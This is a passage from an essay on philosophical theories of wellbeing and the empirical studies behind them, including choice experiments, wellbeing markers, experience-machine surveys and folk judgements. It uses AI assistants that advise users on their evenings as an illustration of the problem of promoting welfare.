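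Much of what people disliked about keeping the money was having chosen to keep it. When the computer decided, the advantage of the more equal outcome over the less equal one was 80 cents smaller on average. An economist who saw only the choices would miss this, conclude that many people like equal splits, and perhaps recommend that a government impose them. Depending on the game, relying on how people felt when they chose for themselves exaggerated the share who were better off with an imposed split by between 7% and a little over 15%.

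When the researchers calculated dollar values from happiness or satisfaction ratings alone, they made the opposite mistake and underestimated how good the more equal outcomes were for the participants, including when the computer assigned those outcomes. So when a government makes someone share, choices overstate the relative benefit to that person, and happiness ratings understate it.

Economists have tried to remove the effect of choosing by letting people pay to avoid a decision altogether. If someone gives up $1 to avoid being asked to share, economists infer that being asked would make that person $1 worse off. Bernheim and his colleagues tried this with three of the games. In one, it gave a value of $3.82, close to the $3.88 from their own method. In another, it gave a value of $4.11 for playing, compared with $5.01 based on the feelings of people who had to play. Opting out is itself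 a choice and can bring guilt. Participants felt bad about doing it, and having the option also made the game less pleasant.

### Whose welfare did the experiment measure?

Anyone who says that choices and happiness ratings both mismeasure welfare needs a third measure to compare them with. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky use people's feelings, weighted by how much those feelings influence their choices. They explicitly judge a person's welfare by her desires, and assume that what she ultimately desires is a state of mind. They acknowledge that this excludes anything a person is, and always will be, unaware of, and cite Nozick's experience machine as a reason why people may object.

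In the terms used earlier, this is close to Parfit's Preference-Hedonism, and it affects what counts as an error. A hedonist who accepts the happiness ratings could say that a participant who expects two options to make her equally happy, but avoids the one with more guilt, is giving guilt too much weight. He would say the mistake is in her choice, because her happiness rating already reflects how unpleasant the guilt is. The seven games could not prove him wrong, because they show what influences people, not how much it should count.

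An objective-list theorist who includes virtue might instead think that the method misses a benefit of choosing to share. Someone who decides to share acts generously, which she does not do if the computer imposes the same split. If acting generously is good for her, choosing to share is to that extent better for her than the imposed split, even if she feels the same either way.

The weight on guilt is also hard to interpret. A participant might share to avoid feeling guilty, or because she thinks she owes the stranger something, a motive Sen would call commitment. In the second case, she feels guilty about keeping the money because she believes it was wrong. Either way, she reports guilt when she keeps the money and little guilt when the computer keeps it for her. The researchers found almost nothing beyond the seven feelings that made people more likely to share, but their check would not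 detect a sense of duty that rose and fell with guilt. If duty was her motive, a self-interest filter would exclude her choice, and the weight estimated from it would reflect her principles as well as her welfare.

These objections apply to claims about which measure is wrong, and by how many cents. They don't undermine the finding that the measures differ. Anyone can confirm that people's choices respond to guilt more than their happiness ratings predict, and that the same $4 feels different when a computer assigns it.

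### Satisfaction is not pleasure, and choice is not desire

A disagreement between measures of wellbeing is not necessarily a disagreement between theories, because each measure differs from the theory it seems to represent. Reported happiness seems to be the hedonist's measure, choice the desire theorist's, and an index of health and education the objective-list theorist's.

Bernheim and his colleagues show how this happens with an imaginary man called Norman, who has only two feelings that matter. His hunger is at 3 and his tiredness at 6, where higher numbers are more comfortable. Asked how happy he is, he says 4. Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5. Both answers can be honest:

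happiness: ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4

satisfaction: ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 6 = 5

Norman associates the word "happiness" more with having eaten and "satisfaction" more with having energy, so he weights his feelings differently in each answer. To judge how pleasant Norman's life is, a hedonist must decide which weights are right, and the meanings of two English words are a poor guide. The experiment suggests that real people do something similar. Compared with their choices, participants' ratings of happiness and satisfaction seemed to reflect pleasant feelings, such as pride, more than unpleasant ones, such as guilt.

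One reply is that people don't combine anything when they answer survey questions, and just notice how good they feel overall. Bernheim and his colleagues think this unlikely, given how much answers depend on wording. A hedonist might still insist that this feeling exists and that surveys measure it badly, but would then have a theory of wellbeing without a measure he could trust.

Life satisfaction is even further from pleasure because it involves a judgement. A doctoral student may be miserable most days yet very satisfied with her life because she is doing what she set out to do. A desire theorist might find her reported satisfaction more useful than a hedonist would. Life satisfaction and choice may therefore agree because both respond to people's goals, and their agreement does little to reassure hedonists.

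Choice can likewise differ from desire in ways that have nothing to do with pleasure. As part of a larger survey in March 2025, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky asked about 500 people to consider raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10% to 30%, as a way to help people control their spending. Of them, 44% said they would be better off with the higher penalty if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3% said so if the government imposed it. They also expected to feel much more anger and irritation if it was compulsory. The fact that someone chooses to bind herself with such a penalty therefore doesn't show that she wants anyone else to impose it on her.

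The researchers asked another group whether they would get better results if they spent more time planning their finances, health or careers. The share who said yes ranged from 71% for careers to 84% for health. When the researchers asked those people why they didn't plan more, between 45% and 49% gave at least one reason to do with how planning felt, such as stress, being overwhelmed or dislike of the complexity. A person who puts off looking at her pension because she finds it unpleasant may still want a good pension very much, so an observer shouldn't infer from the delay that she cares little about retirement.

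Both surveys asked about imagined situations, and people may overestimate how angry a rule would make them after a year in force. Still, an AI assistant could easily face the problem the surveys describe. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to lock her phone at eleven every night and keeps the setting for months. Her ratings of her evenings go up, so both her choice and her mood indicate that the lock is good for her. If the assistant then locks the phone of a man with the same habits who never asked for it, he may be worse off, even if he sleeps as well as she does.

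## Can assumptions that every theory accepts give enough guidance?

The man whose phone locks at eleven may resent it, but few people would deny that sleeping better does him some good. A hedonist will say that it makes him feel better the next day, and a desire theorist will say that it helps him do more of what he wants. Several philosophers have tried to collect enough uncontroversial claims like this one to guide decisions about people's welfare without settling what welfare is.

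### Nine markers of wellbeing

Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, drew up a list for governments that want to measure how well their citizens are doing. The list includes only things that are markers of wellbeing on every mainstream theory, though theorists don't have to agree whether they constitute, produce or indicate it. Many objective-list theorists, for example, think health is good in itself. A hedonist can value it because illness hurts, and a desire theorist because illness gets in the way of most other things people want.

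Taylor counts a theory as mainstream if it is widely held and has survived long enough for other academics to test it. Besides the three theories already described, he includes the life-satisfaction theory, on which wellbeing consists in a positive attitude to one's own life, and neo-Aristotelian theories, on which it consists in developing and exercising human capacities.

| Marker | Who thinks it is part of wellbeing itself |
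|---|---|
| Happiness | Hedonists, and some objective theorists |
| Health | Many objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians |
| Life satisfaction | Life-satisfaction theorists |
| Success in one's central goals or values | Desire theorists, and some objective-list theorists |
| Supportive personal relationships | Some objective-list theorists and neo-Aristotelians |
| Personal development | Neo-Aristotelians, and some objective-list theorists |
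| Leisure | Some objective-list theorists |
| Adequate income or resources | Nobody |
| Rewarding employment | Nobody |

He began the list with happiness and health, which he thinks have the best support from theorists and from common sense. He then looked for candidates that also correlate with markers already on the list, and added income and employment last. People without enough money struggle to get most of the other things in the table, although no mainstream theorist thinks a salary is good in itself.

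A marker has to be right most of the time and in a variety of contexts. Taylor gives no figure for this and calls it largely a matter of common sense. For example, studies suggest that religion tends to improve people's lives, but it has ruined the lives of some cult members.

He also warns against assuming that whatever measures wellbeing is worth increasing. Suppose people who smile a lot are usually doing well, but smiling has no effect on how well they are doing. Counting smiles would then be a reasonable way to measure wellbeing, but a drug that only made people smile would do them no good.

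Anyone who acts on a marker therefore has to know whether it constitutes wellbeing or merely indicates it, and the theorists disagree about this. Suppose an assistant makes the woman with the phone more satisfied with her life by persuading her to expect less from it. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in life satisfaction will call this a gain, unless he adds a condition about how she came to be satisfied. A hedonist will call it a gain only if she also feels better. Both could accept life satisfaction as a marker when they were only measuring it, but they disagree once the assistant tries to increase it.

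Like Fletcher's list, the markers have no weights, so everyone can accept them and still not know whether the woman was better off with an evening of messages from friends or a novel. Taylor concedes that a single theory would give a more detailed picture, but he thinks losing a little detail is worth it for a list that most people could support.

### Advice for one person

Governments may lose little guidance by relying only on assumptions that every theory accepts. In a chapter of *Well-Being in Contemporary Society*, edited by Søraker, van der Rijt and colleagues (2015), Taylor considers cases where the theories disagree. Hedonists count the pleasures of loafing around as part of wellbeing, but Aristotelians may not. The theories also disagree about whether people benefit when their desires come true without their knowledge. Taylor replies that such cases are unusual, and that governments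 have to rely on what is true of most people. In a footnote, he gives the example of a vaccine that would benefit an overwhelming majority, which is a good reason for a government to buy it but not to force it on people who would not benefit.

Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, gives three reasons why policymakers face less disagreement than philosophers do. Policymakers stay out of much of private life, make rules for groups rather than individuals, and can ignore imaginary cases. In one example, a woman wants to buy her spouse a birthday present, but trying to think of the perfect one causes her severe anxiety. Buying the present may be good for her on a desire theory and bad for her on a mental-state theory. A liberal government should not encourage or discourage birthday presents, so it doesn't need to know which theory is right.

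An AI assistant is in a different position, because it deals with one person at a time, and often with the private matters that a government leaves alone. A user may well ask it whether to bother with a present this year. It can still ignore the experience machine, but it can't ignore cases in which friends deceive each other. The assumptions that every theory accepts may therefore give an assistant too little guidance, even though they give a health ministry enough.

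### Wren-Lewis on psychological wellbeing

The philosopher Sam Wren-Lewis's chapter in the same collection as Taylor's starts from measures that psychologists already use. He groups them as "personal wellbeing", which covers how people feel about their lives and their eudaimonic wellbeing, roughly whether they have a sense of purpose and are developing their potential. As Hersch summarises the argument, Wren-Lewis makes three claims that he thinks supporters of different theories can accept: high personal wellbeing usually indicates that someone's life is going well, people usually care about it, and it usually benefits them in other ways, by helping them think and motivating them.

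In an earlier article, *Well-Being as a Primary Good* (Wren-Lewis 2013), he justified policies on psychological wellbeing differently, by treating this wellbeing as a primary good, which is something a state should provide because people need it to pursue whatever they take a good life to be. A depressed person will find it harder to pursue pleasure, knowledge or anything else. A government could therefore fund treatment for depression without deciding which of these pursuits is best.

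### Pragmatic subjectivism

Haybron and Tiberius (2015) think in *Well-Being Policy* that respect for persons forbids policymakers to assume any view of wellbeing, subjectivist or objectivist. Policymakers should instead promote what the people affected see as good for themselves, which means "pleasure for hedonists" and excellence for Aristotelians. Haybron and Tiberius call this pragmatic subjectivism. It is pragmatic because it is a rule for making policy, and they allow that people can be wrong about what is good for them.

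The rule is to defer to people's personal welfare values, the things they value as part of their own welfare. Haybron and Tiberius favor these over ordinary preferences because they are more robust and because they concern the person's own good. The woman may prefer to scroll on her phone at eleven at night without thinking that scrolling is part of a good life for her. If she thinks that reading is, a pragmatic subjectivist would help her read, regardless of his own opinion of novels.

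### Hersch's three requirements

Hersch argues that all these attempts fail because a theory-free account would have to be about wellbeing as a whole, give useful guidance, and avoid relying on a substantive theory, all at once.

Wren-Lewis's argument about primary goods doesn't meet the requirement to cover wellbeing as a whole. It supports policies that promote psychological wellbeing, but welfare may include more than that. Hersch adds that this isn't a criticism if Wren-Lewis never meant to offer a general account.

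The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that anyone needs a general account of wellbeing. She thinks that what counts as wellbeing depends on the context, and that most decisions don't involve every part of a person's welfare. Hersch agrees about most decisions, but points out that a prime minister who divides a budget between health, education and defence has to compare what each does for people's lives as a whole. An app that only tracks sleep can use a narrow idea of wellbeing, but an assistant that helps someone decide whether to sleep, study or see a friend has to make the same kind of comparison as the prime minister, on a smaller scale.

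Hersch objects that Wren-Lewis's three claims, like Hausman's account, give too little guidance when measures conflict. A claim about what is "usually" true doesn't settle whether to trust a person's choices or her personal wellbeing in a particular case.

Hersch finds pragmatic subjectivism more promising, but argues that it faces a dilemma. Haybron and Tiberius say that all the major theories agree about what matters most for most people in practice, and that most people value those things too. If policymakers act only on those points of agreement, they don't need pragmatic subjectivism, because any of the theories would lead them to the same policies. If they go further, they need some reason to think that people's values are a good guide to their welfare. Haybron and Tiberius say that people tend not to be radically mistaken, but Hersch asks how they could know this without a standard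 of what is good for people. Haybron and Tiberius would also need a way to separate personal welfare values from a person's other values, which they leave for another occasion and which raises all the problems of the self-interest filter.

When theories of wellbeing disagree about which of two options is better for someone, any answer contradicts at least one of them. An account that never contradicts a theory therefore cannot rank the options in such cases, and the studies of Facebook, jobs and small sums of money suggest that there are quite a few. But as Hersch accepts, an account can be more or less useful. One that only rules out some bad options still gives a little guidance, and how much we need depends on the decision.

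### Replies for Haybron and Tiberius

Haybron and Tiberius could reply that they never needed to show that people's values are accurate, because their main argument is about respect. A doctor who accepts a competent patient's refusal of treatment doesn't have to believe that refusing is good for the patient. Policymakers could likewise defer to people's values because those people's lives are at stake. This reply works, but Hersch wants an account of wellbeing to give us some reason to believe that what we promote benefits people. If respect is the only reason to follow people's values, then success in promoting them doesn't show that anyone is better off.

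They can also answer part of Hersch's demand for a standard. They claim that even experts are quite likely to be wrong about the nature of wellbeing. Hersch objects that they could be confident of this only by comparing the experts' views with the truth, but disagreement among the experts is enough to justify that confidence. If five experts hold five incompatible theories, at least four are wrong, and we can know this without knowing which ones. A government that picked one of the five at random would have at most a one-in-five chance of being right.

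Ordinary people disagree too, so most of them may also be wrong. Suppose there are five theories, one of them true, and a fifth of citizens hold each. Deferring to each citizen's own view then applies the right theory to a fifth of them. A government that imposes one theory at random has a one-in-five chance of applying the right theory to everyone and a four-in-five chance of applying it to no one. The two approaches are equally accurate on average, but deference avoids the risk of getting everyone's welfare wrong at once, which gives people who worry about that risk a reason to prefer it.

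Haybron and Tiberius could reply that their account is not redundant where theories agree, because it gives people a better justification. If a hedonist minister funds clinics because health brings pleasure, an Aristotelian citizen gets a good clinic for a reason she rejects. A pragmatic subjectivist can instead justify the clinic by pointing to something each citizen already values.

Pragmatic subjectivism is in some ways better suited to an assistant than to a government, since an assistant can ask one person what she thinks is good for her. But an assistant that talks to her every day can also change her answer, and the account has no rule for which answer the assistant should follow.

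### Endorsed veridical experiences

Hersch stops trying to avoid theories of wellbeing and looks for a compromise between them. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust when they meet contrary evidence. Hersch tries to reduce each family of theories to its hard core and to satisfy all the cores together.

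He explains the idea with three people who want to watch sport on television. Amy follows basketball, Ben tennis and Casey relay racing, but they can agree on volleyball because Amy mainly likes games with a ball, Ben likes games without physical contact, and Casey likes team sports.

For wellbeing, Hersch settles on three conditions:

- Experience: only a person's experiences can be part of her welfare. This represents hedonism and other theories about mental states.
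- Endorsement: only states that she endorses can be part of her welfare. This represents desire theories, but is broader, since she can approve of something without having wanted it.
- Existence: only things that actually occur can be part of her welfare. This represents objective-list theories.

Together they imply that welfare consists of endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences of real things, where the person approves of the experience. An enjoyable dinner with loyal friends would count.

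Hersch had the most trouble with the condition for objective-list theories. He considered requiring that a thing be objectively good for the person, but this would be circular, since we would already have to know what is good for her. Requiring some form of human excellence would suit Aristotelians but exclude theorists whose lists have nothing to do with excellence. Requiring only that the thing exist covers all of these theorists, but it seems too weak. The pleasure that someone feels on Nozick's experience machine really occurs, so it meets the condition taken literally. But Hersch means the condition to exclude any benefit that rests on a false belief, as the word "veridical" suggests.

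Even on that reading, the compromise gives up what is distinctive about objective-list theories, since it holds that nothing can benefit people unless they experience and endorse it. It implies that the researcher who never hears of the cure gains nothing from it, although an objective-list theorist who values achievement and a desire theorist who counts her wish to cure the disease would both say that she does. The compromise also conflicts with hedonism. If the ascetic who fears for his soul feels a pleasure he disapproves of, a hedonist counts it as a benefit, but Hersch's account does not. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues directly against the idea that different goods must be combined before they can benefit anyone. He thinks that pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy are separate elements of wellbeing.

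Hersch accepts that his account will miss things that particular theories count. A more serious problem is that it can contradict a verdict that all the theories share. Suppose the researcher has to choose between two jobs that differ in only a few ways. In the first, her work will lead to the cure she never hears of, and she will enjoy malicious gossip every day but be ashamed of enjoying it. In the second, her work will lead nowhere, but the coffee is better, and she will enjoy it without shame. The invented scores below show how much these differences are worth to her.

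| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Endorsed veridical experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 5 (the gossip) | 5 (the cure she wanted) | 5 (the achievement) | 0 |
| Second job | 2 (the coffee) | 2 (the coffee) | 2 (the coffee) | 2 (the coffee) |

All three theories rank the first job higher. The compromise ranks the second higher, because the gossip fails the endorsement condition and the cure fails the experience condition, while the coffee meets every condition. The compromise therefore isn't common ground between the theories, since it can reverse a ranking they all share.

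Hersch could reply that his account is meant to be useful for policy rather than true, and that governments rarely face choices like this one. He also suggests that an index with one measure for each condition may be the best way to measure welfare on his account. If the index added the three measures, the cure and the gossip would raise the first job's score, which might avoid the reversal. But the index would then count things that meet only one condition, so it would no longer measure endorsed veridical experiences.

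### Ranking only where the theories agree

A designer who wants to avoid such reversals could have the system rank one option above another only when every theory does. This rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, but uses theories in place of a person's choices. Suppose the woman has a free evening and four ways to spend it. The scores are again invented. Each column has its own scale, so we can compare numbers only within a column.

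| Option | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Calling a friend | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| A series | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| A demanding course | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The theories agree on only two of the six pairs of options. Calling a friend ranks above both sleep and the series in every column. The other four pairs have no agreed ranking. For example, the course comes last for the hedonist and the desire theorist but first for the objective-list theorist.

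Ranking only two of the six pairs can still be useful. If the woman asks how to spend her evening, the system can rule out sleep and the series, since calling a friend is better on every theory. That leaves two of the four options. But if her friend doesn't answer the phone, the system can't rule out anything. How much guidance the rule gives depends on whether one of the options is good in every way, as seeing friends often is.

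The system could rank more pairs by allowing for error in the scores. Suppose the scores are too imprecise for a one-point difference to mean anything, so we treat such differences as ties. The objective-list theorist then has no real ground for preferring the course (9) to calling a friend (8), while the other two theorists still have good grounds for the opposite preference, so calling a friend ranks above the course. Sleep also ranks above the series, because the series' lead in the first two columns no longer counts and sleep still leads by 6 to 3 in the last. Four of the six pairs now have a ranking. This requires no comparison between theories, but somebody has to decide how accurate the scores are. If the hedonist's scores are precise to half a point, the series keeps its lead in that column and sleep no longer ranks above it.

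The course still has no ranking against sleep or the series. Following the majority of theories would put it below both, by two to one, but the result depends on which theories are counted. Taylor counts neo-Aristotelian theories separately from objective-list theories. If a neo-Aristotelian scored the options as the objective-list theorist does, the count would be tied.

Pragmatic subjectivism would settle every pair if the woman held one of these theories about her own life. If she is a hedonist, the system should suggest calling her friend, and if she shares the objective-list theorist's values, it should suggest the course. But most people don't have a theory. She may say, truthfully, that she values both her friends and her education, which doesn't settle which option the system should suggest.

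### Leaving it to the user

Letting her choose is usually the right way to handle the remaining pairs. A designer can have several reasons for doing this, and they lead to different systems.

He may think that whatever she chooses is better for her because she chooses it, which is a fairly crude desire theory. He may think that she is the best judge of her own good, so her choice is evidence of her welfare. He must then show that she is a competent judge under each theory of wellbeing he takes seriously. Or he may think that the decision is hers because it is her evening, whether or not she decides well. He then defers to her out of respect for her autonomy and makes no claim about her welfare.

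The difference shows in what the system does with her choices afterwards. Suppose her friend is away for a month, and on 20 evenings the woman chooses between sleep and the series, picking the series 16 times. A system that treats her choices as evidence will conclude from the 4 to 1 ratio that the series is better for her, just as an observer might have concluded about the phone from her hundred evenings. It will tell her so if she asks. A system that deferred to her out of respect has learned what she tends to do, but not which is better for her. If she asks, it should say that the answer depends on how much she cares about enjoying the evening compared with being rested, and leave the decision to her.

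A designer who thinks autonomy is part of wellbeing has a further reason to defer. Hooker includes autonomy among his elements, and Taylor thinks there is a case for adding it to his markers. But if autonomy is one good among several, the others can outweigh it. Suppose making her own decision is worth 2 points to the woman on the objective-list theorist's scale. If she chooses the series, her evening is worth 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than the 6 she would get if somebody sent her to bed. A designer who thinks she should decide anyway must rely on a principle about how to treat people, not only on a view of what benefits them.

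Deferring to her choice doesn't remove the designer's influence either. If the next episode starts automatically, she will probably watch more of the series than if the screen goes dark. The designer has to pick one of these defaults before she has chosen anything.

### What AI developers tell their models

Companies that build general assistants have to give their models some instructions about users' welfare, and they have mostly relied on claims that supporters of many theories could accept. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment. It tells them not to flatter people or encourage them to depend on the model in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It treats honesty, connection with other people and personal growth as signs of real care for a user, and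 asks the models to respect her right to make her own decisions about her life. In its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells its models to avoid flattery, and in the October 2025 version it added that they should support a user's ties to the world outside the conversation.

These instructions work much like Taylor's list of markers, which also includes supportive relationships and personal development. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could each explain why a model should encourage both.

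Some of the instructions are less neutral. Asking whether a user would endorse her dependence if she reflected on it is close to asking about her idealised desires. An objective-list theorist might think she is losing a valuable skill even if she would be happy to lose it. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with flattery that pleases her and has no bad effects. The developers can reply that honesty is about how a model should treat people, whatever its effect on their welfare. That is a good reason not to flatter users, but it means the instructions combine claims about what benefits people with principles about how to treat them.

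Like the markers, the instructions have no exact weights. If the woman asks a model whether to spend her evening on the phone to her friend or on the course, it can cite connection with others as a reason for the call and personal growth as a reason for the course. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to let her decide, but that doesn't help her if she asked because she couldn't decide.

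## Could a system leave the theory open and learn it?

A designer who can't settle the weights of these goods might leave the problem to the system. It would start out uncertain which of hedonism, the desire theory and an objective-list theory is true, and gather evidence until one became more probable than the others. If that worked, the designer could build a system that estimates people's welfare without deciding what welfare is himself.

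### Putting probabilities on theories

The designer gives each theory a starting probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For each theory, he also says how likely various observations would be if that theory were true, which links the theory to the data. When the system observes something, D, it uses Bayes's theorem to revise the probability of each theory, T:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

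The left-hand side is the theory's probability after the observation. P(D) is how likely the observation was overall, averaged across the theories.

Much of what such a system could learn would not help it determine which theory is true. Suppose it asks the woman with the phone how she feels on 20 evenings of reading and 20 of scrolling, and finds that reading brings her more pleasure. A desire theorist and an objective-list theorist can both accept this. The system can also find out what she wants from an evening and how much of the novel she remembers a month later. With enough data, it could work out how well each evening went by every theory's standard without learning which standard measures her welfare.

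To learn which theory is right, a system needs observations that are more likely under one theory than under another, and her hundred evenings don't provide them. Earlier, an observer who went by her mood and an observer with a list of goods each found a size of bias that led them to expect exactly 80 evenings of scrolling. If hedonism starts with a probability of 0.5, its rivals share the other 0.5, and her choices have the same likelihood L under all of them, then the probability of hedonism after observing her choices is 0.5L / (0.5L + 0.5L) = 0.5.

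The theories need not tie if the designer considers larger biases less likely. The observer with the list has to suppose a bias of 2.886, while the observer who goes by mood needs only 1.886. If the designer thinks the larger bias is half as likely as the smaller one, the probability of hedonism rises to two-thirds. But the same reasoning would most favor the theory that whatever people choose is best for them, since it needs no bias. That result would come from the designer's assumption that people seldom act against their own good, even though it would look like something the system had learned.

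### What one refusal shows

Judgements about unusual cases seem more promising, because the theories disagree about those cases. Suppose the woman turns down a lifetime in Nozick's experience machine, and the designer thinks this refusal has a likelihood of 0.4 if hedonism is true and 0.8 if it is false. The probability of hedonism falls to one third:

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

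But he might attribute her refusal to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. On that explanation, she would be equally likely to refuse whether or not hedonism is true.

| How the designer explains her refusal | Likelihood if hedonism is true | Likelihood if it is false | Hedonism after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can partly tell what is good for her | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
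| Status quo bias | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| An even chance of either | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The designer can set the likelihoods in the first row at 0.4 and 0.8 only if he assumes that people have some ability to recognise what is good for them. A doctor can say how likely a cough is if the patient has flu, because flu causes coughs, but the truth of hedonism doesn't cause anyone to accept or refuse a machine. The designer's assumption is Hausman's condition that the chooser be a competent judge, applied to theories of wellbeing rather than to evenings.

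The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* makes a similar point about Nozick's argument. The fact that most people care about reality doesn't imply that reality is good for them, just as the popularity of wealth doesn't imply that everyone ought to value it. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because it is valuable, though bias is a competing explanation.

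Asking more people may not settle whether hedonism is true. Suppose 80% of a very large group refuse the machine. If hedonism were true and people were good judges, only about 40% would have refused, so the designer can rule out that combination. But if people are biased enough by attachment to the lives they have, 80% would refuse whichever theory is true. If the designer began by thinking bias and good judgement equally likely, his probability for hedonism ends up at one third and stays there however many more people he asks. If he began by thinking bias 90% likely, it ends up at 47%, and if he thought bias 10% likely, at 9%.

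Even an unbiased refusal might not be about the woman's own good. Nozick asked people whether they would plug in, and she might say no because her mother would miss her, or because she thinks it would be a cowardly way to live. Nozick told readers to set aside the needs of others, but she may not manage to. The designer needs a self-interest filter here too to use her answer as evidence about welfare.

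### Testing for status quo bias

Researchers can at least study how biased the refusals are. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% preferred reality in a later study by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version of the scenario.

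The philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the scenario round. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should want to get out of this one. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported his results:

| What the students heard about their real lives | Chose reality |
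|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still explains the refusals partly by status quo bias, and suggests that risk aversion may contribute.

De Brigard's samples were small: the 13% who chose prison were 3 of 24 students. As Weijers points out, we can't tell how much of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from the scenarios and how much from the different groups of students. Basil Smith objected that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine also leaves behind everyone she knows, so she may stay for those relationships and not because she dislikes change. Smith's own experiments suggest that this makes the bias against change look larger than it is, though Weijers thinks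 some of it would remain.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what a stranger called Boris should do. In a 2011 version, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect to the machine when the description neutralised the influence of the status quo, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it didn't. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. A designer who agreed would leave the probability assigned to hedonism roughly unchanged.

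These experiments are useful, but they can't measure bias without some view of which reasons are good. Weijers defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same, but a desire theorist may see nothing inappropriate in a woman's wish to go on living her own life. Weijers also counted some students as having an overactive imagination because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it. Whether "it's unnatural" is a confusion or a good reason depends on whether reality is good for people, which the survey was supposed to help us find out.

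Other mistakes are easier to identify. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored something the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Any theorist can discount those answers. Philosophers seem to be no more careful. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made this kind of mistake, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

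### Judging how other people's lives go

Surveys can also ask people to judge more ordinary lives that involve no machines. For *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues recruited 1,253 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them a description of one man's life. A third read about a painter called Richard, and the rest read about a soccer player or an investor. The researchers varied how happy the man was, how far his career was what he wanted, or how much he achieved, and kept the other two as steady as they could. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him.

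| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

All three factors affected how participants rated Richard's life, and happiness had the largest effect. This was mainly because participants rated the unhappy Richard's life far lower than any other. The three factors had rather similar effects between the neutral and high versions.

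In a second study, with 1,128 people, Bronsteen and colleagues compared happiness with getting what you want, and then with success. In one version of a story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is happy, but wishes she were a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is that ballerina and still wants to be, but feels bad from morning to night. Across Jenny and two similar characters, those who were happy without getting what they wanted scored 5.57, and those who got it but were unhappy scored 3.71. In the comparison with success, happy but unsuccessful characters scored 5.02, and successful but unhappy ones scored 3.89.

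A designer who trusts these judgements would raise the probability of hedonism, but the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody can tell whether the happy Jenny is as happy as the successful Jenny is successful. If she has more happiness than the other has success, she may score higher for that reason, even if happiness is no more important than success. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore put more trust in a statistical analysis of how happy, satisfied and successful participants thought each character was. Perceived happiness was again the best predictor of how well they thought her life was going, but perceived satisfaction and success also predicted it. If participants were strict hedonists, neither should make a difference once happiness is held fixed.

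Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron found a similar pattern in a 2019 manuscript that Bronsteen and colleagues describe. Participants read about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him, and rated him before and after learning of the deception. Their ratings depended mostly on how he felt, though the deception lowered some of them. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% who refused the machine. If people think a deceived man is doing quite well because he is cheerful, they should think the same of someone on the machine. Perhaps they refuse the machine for reasons other than their own welfare, or perhaps their judgements about welfare change when they imagine the life from inside.

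The deception also counted for more when people were asked whether the man was doing well or had a good life than when they were asked whether he was happy. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron studied this effect of wording further by asking 283 participants to compare pairs of equally contented people, such as a slave owner and a doctor in the American South of the early 1800s. About three-quarters rated the slave owner as just as happy as the doctor and doing just as well, but most of them rated his life as less good. A system that asked people whether someone "leads a good life" would therefore collect moral judgements along with judgements about welfare, and might wrongly infer that virtue is one of the things that benefit people.

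Professional philosophers differ again. Bronsteen and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 13% of philosophers accepted hedonism, 19% the desire theory and 53% an objective-list theory. 77% also said they would not enter the experience machine. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey. Only about one in six of those had to answer the question on wellbeing, though the others could choose to.

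A system should give hedonism less probability if philosophers are the better judges, and probably more if ordinary people are. Philosophers may have the same intuitions as everyone else and reject them after considering the arguments, which would be a reason to trust philosophers. But philosophy may also attract unusual people, or train them to see cases as their teachers do. More thought doesn't guarantee agreement. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* has four authors, of whom one accepts Nozick's argument, two reject it and one is ambivalent.

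### A method or a theory?

All these updates rely on what people think when they consider a case. A system that learns this way may already have adopted a theory, on which a person's welfare is whatever she would endorse after reflection.

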